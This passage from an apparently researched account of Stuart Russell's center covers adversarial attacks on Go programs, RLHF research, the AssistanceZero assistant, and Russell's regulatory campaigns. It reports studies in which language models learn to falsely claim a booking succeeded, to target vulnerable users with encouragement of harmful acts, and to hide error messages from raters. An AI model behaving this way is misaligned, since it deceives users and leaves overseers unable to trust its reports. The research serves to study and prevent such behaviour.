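| KataGo after nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first attacker in the table found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The others all used versions of the encirclement. The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually produce a secure program. They suspect the weakness comes from learning by self-play, since changing the network didn't remove it.

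Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but the result also matters for RLHF because the reward model is a neural network too. If the reward model has weaknesses like KataGo's, training can teach the language model to exploit them without anyone intending an attack.

### From recommendations to chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In his progress report of May 2023, Russell called this "a turning point" and an opportunity for the Center to pay more attention to regulation. The research changed more slowly. Only one of the papers the report lists for the previous year has language models in its title. But by 2024, several of the Center's researchers were studying what RLHF teaches a model to do.

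Some of them had already studied a similar problem in recommender systems. A system that earns its reward from people's reactions can increase the reward by changing the people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by the Center doctoral student Micah Carroll with Dragan and colleagues, proposed a way to check for this before a company releases a new algorithm. The company would train a model on past clicks to predict how the new algorithm would change users' tastes. It would then compare that change with one it considers safe, such as the change under random recommendations, and penalise the algorithm for the difference.

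In a simulation, an algorithm trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on this measure than one that considered only the next click. The next-click algorithm scored 40% worse than an algorithm with the penalty. The method also penalises good changes that aren't on the list of safe ones.

Deciding which changes are good proved harder. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first, so the first one earns the system a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and every later one earns +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps. A system that always uses Bob's initial preferences wouldn't show him any, but if he had started out as a believer, it would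 show him conspiracy theories forever.

The paper, which Russell and Dragan helped write, compares eight definitions of what it means to serve a person whose preferences change. Each one either allowed influence that people would object to or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing. The simplest form of the Center's own proposal assumes that preferences are fixed, and it has the same difficulty. The paper ends with some optimism, since people manage to help one another acceptably without such a theory.

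### Language models that manipulate their users

Companies usually pay people to rate a model's answers, but they are increasingly interested in using free ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models.

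In one setting, the model tried to book tickets for users, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In a setting that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement.

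Few real users would reward that, so the researchers reduced the share who did. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Two remedies gave mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model then discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

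### Raters who see only part of the work

Paid raters can also be misled if they don't see everything a model does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it, or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

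Suppose that skipping the program is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to fix it. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure values the log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding the error therefore looks much better to the rater than showing it, although it is worse. With these numbers, hiding an error improves the rating unless the rater thinks the chance of a concealed failure is above 83%.

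Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". In the opposite fault, "overjustification", an assistant wastes effort proving that it did well, for instance by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. The researchers proved that, if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a system that is ideal by RLHF's standard but not by the person's true standard must have at least one of these faults.

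RLHF could do better if it accounted for what raters can't see. In four small tests, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. In practice nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. Even with that knowledge, the ratings sometimes don't contain enough information to work out what the rater wants.

These results show that RLHF can reward deception, but not how often it does so in real products. Williams and colleagues used no real users. They also point out that a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A developer can therefore avoid the worst of the targeting by not training on users' ratings. The problem Lang and colleagues describe would remain, because their rater could be anyone. Paid raters can also still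 be misled. Another 2024 experiment, with real people, found that RLHF could teach models to mislead them about facts and code. In 2025, as Gleave recounts, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of one of its models because it flattered users so much.

### Looking inside a chess program

If raters can't tell what a system is doing from its behaviour, researchers might find out by examining the system itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They removed its tree search and tested whether the network alone looks ahead to future moves or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

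They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. For each one, they ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the internal values for one square from the second run into the first. If the network's choice changed, those values mattered. The values for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. Replacing them at one layer could reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads the network's internal values, and it predicted the player's best second move with 92% accuracy.

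The puzzles were chosen to favour look-ahead, so the result doesn't mean that the network plans in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but this varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that the network's learned habits can override its look-ahead, so researchers who find a plan inside a network can't assume that the network will follow it.

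### AssistanceZero

Despite its faults, RLHF worked on large problems, while assistance games did not. Earlier experiments with assistance games had used fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting a particular kind of fruit. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. A human player sees the plan of a house, but an assistant does not. Both can move, place blocks and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 space. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each mistake.

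The researchers first trained the assistant with a simulated human using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which the assistant tries actions and repeats those that earn reward. The resulting assistant was no help. Its reward depended on the human's actions as well as its own, and even a sensible guess about the house was often wrong. Early in training, it learned mainly that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points, so it came to do almost nothing. With several adjustments, it built 7% of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

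AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go and chess, whose tree search relies on knowing the rules and the goal. An assistant doesn't know the goal or what the human will do next, so its network has to predict both. The network has four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions is;
- how much reward to expect from now on;
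- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the human might take next.

The search uses the first output to choose which actions to try. It simulates each action, estimates the reward with the third output, predicts the human's response with the fourth, and continues from there. When it stops, the second output estimates the reward still to come. After each batch of games, the network learns to match the search's choices and to predict the houses and human actions that occurred. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's work from 200 actions to 158. After training, it did just as well without the search.

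### Choosing a human model

The assistant can learn only from the simulated human it practises with, so the choice of human model matters a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three types. Some learned to build as efficiently as possible. Others learned to imitate five people who were recorded building houses over 18 sessions. The third type added a search for good moves to this imitation. The table shows how much of a house one model of each type completed alone.

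| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for efficiency (PPO) | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The efficient models built far too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitators predicted people well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. Imitation with search came closest to human behavior overall and generally produced the best assistants, so the researchers used it for the final comparison.

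The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in much the way companies train language models. One learned to predict a human builder's next action, as a code-completion tool does. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant. The first three columns below show results from games with the simulated human, and the last shows real people's ratings of each assistant's helpfulness, out of 5.

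| Assistant | Human's actions | House completed | Built by assistant | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – | – |
| Prediction | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 4.0 |

In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of the three rated assistants. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and a participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

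This is the best evidence so far that a machine can be useful while it is unsure what a person wants, but it comes from one small world with a single kind of task. The imitation-trained assistant was also a weak comparison because it learned from only nine sessions of expert help. The researchers did not compare against RLHF itself. They explain that people normally compare single responses in RLHF, and that nobody can easily judge whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up.

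The experiment doesn't settle the older argument about off switches either. MIRI's objection concerns machines whose starting beliefs are wrong, but this assistant's were roughly right, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses.

### Assistance games in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how the method could train language models. Messages would replace blocks, and a written task description hidden from the assistant would replace the plan of the house. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge would know the real task, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user.

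Other researchers have since applied assistance games to conversation, though mostly by adding them to existing models. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has a language model list its guesses about the user's goals in ordinary words and revise the list during the conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses such guesses to decide when an assistant should ask a question.

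The calculation resembles the one in the off-switch game. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure which Friday a user means, and the right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Booking immediately is worth 6 on average. If asking a question reduces the value by 1, asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong booking, and having to do so reduces the value by 2, booking immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so the assistant should book without asking.

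In a test of household planning, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions. The method asked about a fifth as many questions and needs no training, but it looks only one step ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't be applied to goals and conversations in natural language.

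*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program, which leaves the important decisions to the programmer. The assistant never guesses the programmer's goals, so it can't misread them, but this also prevents it from helping with anything that depends on knowing them.

Methods that do infer goals still need a model of human behavior. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models prompted to play users, which *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes as the dominant approach in training assistants. The most popular version of this approach is simple and requires no recordings of real users. In Minecraft, the human models made without such recordings were the worst at predicting people. Language models have at least learned from human writing, but an assistant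 trained with them could still learn to help users who behave unlike real people.

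## Stuart Russell's policy work, from the 2021 Reith Lectures to IASEAI

While the Center's researchers tried to make assistance games work, Russell asked governments to restrict the systems that companies were building. In 2021 he was mostly explaining the problem to the public, but by 2026 he wanted governments to keep powerful systems off the market until their makers had proved them safe.

### The Reith Lectures

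Each year the BBC invites a prominent thinker to give the Reith Lectures on the radio. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) notes that he was the first computer scientist to receive the invitation. The BBC broadcast his four lectures in December 2021:

- *The Biggest Event in Human History* argued that machines with general intelligence could give everyone a respectable standard of living, but that people would lose control of them if engineers built them on the standard model.
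- *The Future Role of AI in Warfare* called for a ban on weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill.
- *AI in the Economy* asked what people will do when machines do most of today's work. Russell's answer was mainly services that depend on one person understanding another.
- *AI: A Future for Humans?* proposed the Center's alternative, machines that are unsure what people want.

Russell also objected to talk of an AI arms race. In the BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, he compared general-purpose AI to a digital newspaper, because one reader's copy doesn't stop anyone else from having one. The comparison works for the benefits of AI but less well for its military uses, where one country's advantage is another's loss.

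Russell described corporations as profit-maximising algorithms and said it was silly to blame them because "we're the ones who wrote the rules", according to a summary in the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*.

In the lectures, Russell asked the public to take the problem seriously but asked little of governments, except on weapons. Politicians nevertheless began to invite him. In his 2023 progress report, he lists a lecture for the Speaker of the House of Lords in October 2022, a Foreign Office consultation on existential risk in January 2023, and a meeting at 10 Downing Street that March.

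### Autonomous weapons

Russell had campaigned since 2015 against lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack people without a human decision. His main argument is that they let a handful of people launch an attack with 10,000 drones, which would need roughly 10,000 pilots if the drones were flown remotely. In the second Reith Lecture, he described armed quadcopters as small as a tin of shoe polish and estimated that a shipping container could hold a million of them. They would be weapons of mass destruction even if every one worked as intended, and they would be far cheaper than nuclear weapons.

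In February 2023 Russell argued in *Nature* that Russia's war in Ukraine showed why the world must ban autonomous weapons. The war has given armies a practical reason to want autonomy, because jamming the radio link disables a remotely piloted drone but not one that can finish its mission alone.

He took the case to four audiences that spring, with mixed results:

| Date in 2023 | Audience | What followed |
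|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Summit on military AI, The Hague | About 60 states endorsed a call for "responsible" use, without a ban |
| 23 February | Latin American and Caribbean states, Costa Rica | More than 30 states called for a binding treaty |
| 24 April | House of Lords committee | A report in December urged caution but did not ask for a general ban |
| 18 May | Event at the treaty talks in Geneva | The talks continued without a decision to negotiate a ban |

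Opponents of a ban argue that the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Some add that a machine without fear or anger might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. Russell's argument about numbers still largely holds, because a weapon that identifies its victims accurately is also well suited to killing everyone of a certain description.

Verification is a harder problem for him. The same drone can be piloted or autonomous depending on its software, so a government could sign a treaty and break it with an update. SCAI's *Stuart RUSSELL* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI safety, mentions his work with the United Nations on verifying the nuclear test-ban treaty through seismic monitoring. But a software update leaves no physical trace comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test.

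In July 2023, Russell conceded in a footnote to *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) that a general ban "seems politically difficult." He suggested the smaller step of keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, since the United States and China had both said they wanted this. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and nothing shows that Russell's suggestion led to it.

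The wider campaign against autonomous weapons has won votes at the United Nations but has not secured a ban. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5 in November 2023, and approved others by 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. Russia voted against all three, while the United States supported the first and opposed the third. The resolutions called for reports and consultations and did not restrict any weapon.

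The Geneva talks are held under a convention on inhumane weapons and require consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. Governments had asked the negotiators to draft the elements of an agreement before the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. As of December 2026, no treaty banning autonomous weapons was in force.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the pause to agree on safety rules and independent audits, and that governments impose the pause if the companies would not stop. Russell was among the first to sign the letter.

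Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, objected that only governments could realistically enforce a pause, and that it would be terrible policy for them to do so. Four critics of large language models, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text.

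Russell replied to the first objection by accepting that governments might have to act. In an article for *The Guardian* in April 2023, he argued that they must step in if the big companies refuse to see the risks, according to CHAI's summary, *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023). He later told the Senate that it was wrong to call AI impossible to regulate, since governments had regulated nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, which food safety experts had assured him were subject to far more rules than AI.

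Russell argued that present harms and future risks have a common cause. His usual example is the recommender system, which he says learns to manipulate users because its objective is clicks. He regards this as both a present harm and an early case of the King Midas problem. This is a reasonable answer about manipulation, but it does less to address Gebru and Bender's complaints about labour and data, which concern how companies behave and would remain even if every machine had the right objective.

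No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had also signed the letter, launched a new AI company within four months. The letter did make it easier for politicians to discuss extreme risks, but a six-month pause would probably have achieved little technically. It took the Center until 2025 to build an assistant that could handle uncertainty about a task as simple as building a house from blocks.

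### What he asked of the Senate

On 25 July 2023, Russell testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the other two witnesses.

In his written testimony, Russell said that nobody understands how large language models work. He warned against trusting apparent superhuman ability, citing the Go program that an average player could beat. He argued that language models may have picked up goals of their own, because they learn to imitate human writing and people write to persuade, sell or seduce. He thought it acceptable for a model to pursue such goals on a person's behalf, but not on its own behalf.

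He then proposed a long list of measures:

- licences for AI providers, and registration of hardware, software and perhaps large training runs;
- access for researchers to systems that could manipulate large numbers of people;
- precise definitions of fairness for algorithms and of representative data;
- labels for machine-made content, and rules against showing real people in invented events, except in good-faith satire;
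- an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine;
- a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people;
- immediate withdrawal of any system that copies itself, breaks into other computers, gives guidance on making biological or chemical weapons, or defames real people, possibly with fines;
- a rule against revealing secrets contained in training data;
- a "termination obligation", under which providers must be able to shut down a system and all its copies, and must do so if, for example, it starts to copy itself;
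- a federal agency with the power to make rules;
- an international coordinating body, and perhaps a research organisation modelled on the physics laboratory CERN;
- much more public money for safety research.

The list is based on the principle that providers must show that a product meets safety criteria before they sell it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. But he admitted that nobody could yet write a criterion that would prohibit exactly the systems that threaten humanity, so his basic requirements were necessary for safety but not sufficient.

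They would also work indirectly, because a company that would lose its product if the product copied itself has a strong reason to learn to predict and control the product's behavior.

The most ambitious proposal concerned people who deliberately run unsafe systems. Software is easy to copy, but only a few factories make advanced chips, so Russell suggested that the hardware should check each program before running it. At first, it could check for a digital signature from an authorised producer. Later, each program could come with a mathematical proof of its safety, which the hardware would verify. This relies on proof checking, which can be quick even when the proof was very hard to find. It also requires somebody to state precisely what the proof must establish, so the lack of a safety criterion is a problem here too.

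Russell said little in his testimony about assistance games, the Center's own method. He listed them as one of several lines of research and described them in a footnote as a general framework for provably beneficial AI, with RLHF as a special case. He added that the technology was "far from sufficiently well developed" to serve as a template that the law could require. So he was asking Congress for general safety rules rather than a requirement to build AI on the Center's principles.

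Russell also told the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, that no government agency could match the resources going into these systems (FedScoop, 2023). Putting the burden of proof on companies partly solves this problem, because the proposed agency wouldn't have to find every danger itself, though it would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad proof.

That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework that called for an independent licensing body, close to what Russell wanted. Congress did not enact it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

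In September 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Russell had called on governments worldwide to draw red lines around "unallowable behaviors". In December, he addressed a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in a written statement that drew partly on his July testimony (Russell, 2023). The United States still has no agency of the kind he described.

### The EU AI Act

Europe did pass a law, the AI Act. Russell told the Senate that he had given extensive analysis to the team that first drafted it and had advised members of the European Parliament. The Center went further in its progress report, calling his involvement "instrumental" in raising recommender systems to the "high-risk" category, which carries the Act's strictest duties for permitted systems.

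This is the Center's own claim, and it describes a stage in the negotiations. In June 2023, the Parliament voted for a text that classed the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk, but the negotiators then dropped that provision. The list of high-risk uses in the final law, adopted in 2024, includes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but not social media recommenders in general.

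Other parts of the Act are closer to what Russell asked for. Providers must tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Makers of high-risk systems must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, although many may do the assessment themselves. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks but need no certificate before release. The Act therefore applies Russell's principle more strictly to software that sorts job applications than to the models he worries about most.

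Russell's work on definitions may have had a more lasting effect. From January 2023, he met officials of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to revise its definition of AI. The OECD adopted a new definition that November, and the definition in the EU's AI Act follows it closely. It is not known how much of the wording is his.

The progress report also gives a generous account of a US Supreme Court case. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center, co-wrote a brief arguing that platforms' liability should depend on whether they contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm they use. The report says the brief was mentioned at the hearing. The Court declined to decide how the relevant law, Section 230, applies to recommendations, but the report suggests that it ended up agreeing with the brief's general approach.

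### Talks with Chinese scientists

By 2023 Russell was co-chairing expert groups on AI at the OECD and the World Economic Forum. He also sat on a UNESCO group that helps governments turn its ethical principles into law, and represented the United States in a working group of the Global Partnership on AI. In his Senate testimony, he complained that the many international processes had little coordination and no clear mandate to reach an agreement that included all the major powers.

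Russell also took his policy work to China, spending three days in Beijing in June 2023 to meet senior academics and officials. That October he, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, near Oxford. Gleave's FAR AI helped to organise it.

At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. In his Senate testimony, Russell had already called for keeping systems off the market if they copied themselves, broke into other computers or helped people make biological or chemical weapons. Later dialogues took place in Venice and Shanghai.

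In the dialogues, leading scientists from both countries agreed on what to prohibit, but they could not commit their governments, and their statements do not specify who would check for violations. In September 2025, the Center and two other organisations launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly, asking governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Such an agreement looked unlikely by September 2026, when InternetUA reported that President Trump opposed stricter regulation and had called fears of human extinction "fake".

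### IASEAI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) gave Russell an organisation with its own agenda, whereas his advisory posts had depended on governments and international bodies. He is its president, and Mark Nitzberg, the Center's executive director, served as its interim director. IASEAI brings together people who work on catastrophic risks and people who work on bias, labour and other present harms, the two groups that had quarrelled over the pause letter.

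IASEAI held its first conference at the OECD in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. It called on governments to act on safety just before their leaders met in the same city for the AI Action Summit. At the summit, however, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign even a final declaration with little in it about safety.

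In a question session for the association, Russell explained how he would set red lines. The acceptable failure rate would depend on the harm. A system might be allowed to pass itself off as a person once a month, but the limit for human extinction might be one chance in 100 million a year. Companies would have to show that they met the limit before release, because fining them afterwards would be no use if the harm was extinction.

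The association met again in February 2026, at UNESCO in Paris. It now holds regular meetings, but no government appears to have adopted a rule because of it.

### 2026

That same month, Russell was in New Delhi for another international AI summit. Forster (2026), writing for AFP, and Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, both reported his warning that an "arms race" between technology executives could wipe out humanity. In 2021 Russell had urged people not to think of AI as an arms race, but he now thought that companies were in one and that only governments could end it.

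Russell said the executives largely agreed. According to NDTV, several had told him privately that they wished they could stop, and one thought the best case was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would make governments regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell said that investors would fire an executive who paused alone, and that he took the executives' remarks as a signal to governments to step in. The private conversations are hard to check, but Amodei had said something similar publicly.

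In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, common standards for leading companies in democracies, and an attempt to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement. He compared the plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the race without stopping it.

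Russell rejected the comparison in a column for *The Guardian*. According to InternetUA's summary, he argued that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if this takes more than a year. He thought Amodei's approach was more like Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping to finish the tests in time. He found some common ground in Amodei's view that models above a certain level of capability should need safety certificates.

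Russell again put the acceptable risk of losing control at about one in 100 million a year, and said that some executives estimated the danger at one in ten or one in five. Over a century, his limit would allow a total risk of only about one in a million. Testing could not show that the risk was that low for an event that can happen only once. That would take a proof, or a very strong argument from the system's design, and nobody has either for today's models. Certification on his terms would therefore stop the most powerful systems until someone found such a proof or argument, which is much stricter than a slowdown.

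In a January 2026 interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, Russell said that companies must prove their systems safe and beneficial, but acknowledged that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

Soon after the column, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information in October. OpenAI had applied a safety test before release, as he wanted, but it had chosen the test and judged the result itself.

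In that interview he called perfect alignment unattainable. According to InternetUA, he also said that he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as something engineers can finish once and then leave the machine to work alone. A certificate based on that idea would test whether a machine has the right goals, but on Russell's view it would have to test whether the machine stays open to correction when its goals are wrong, and no regulator has such a test.
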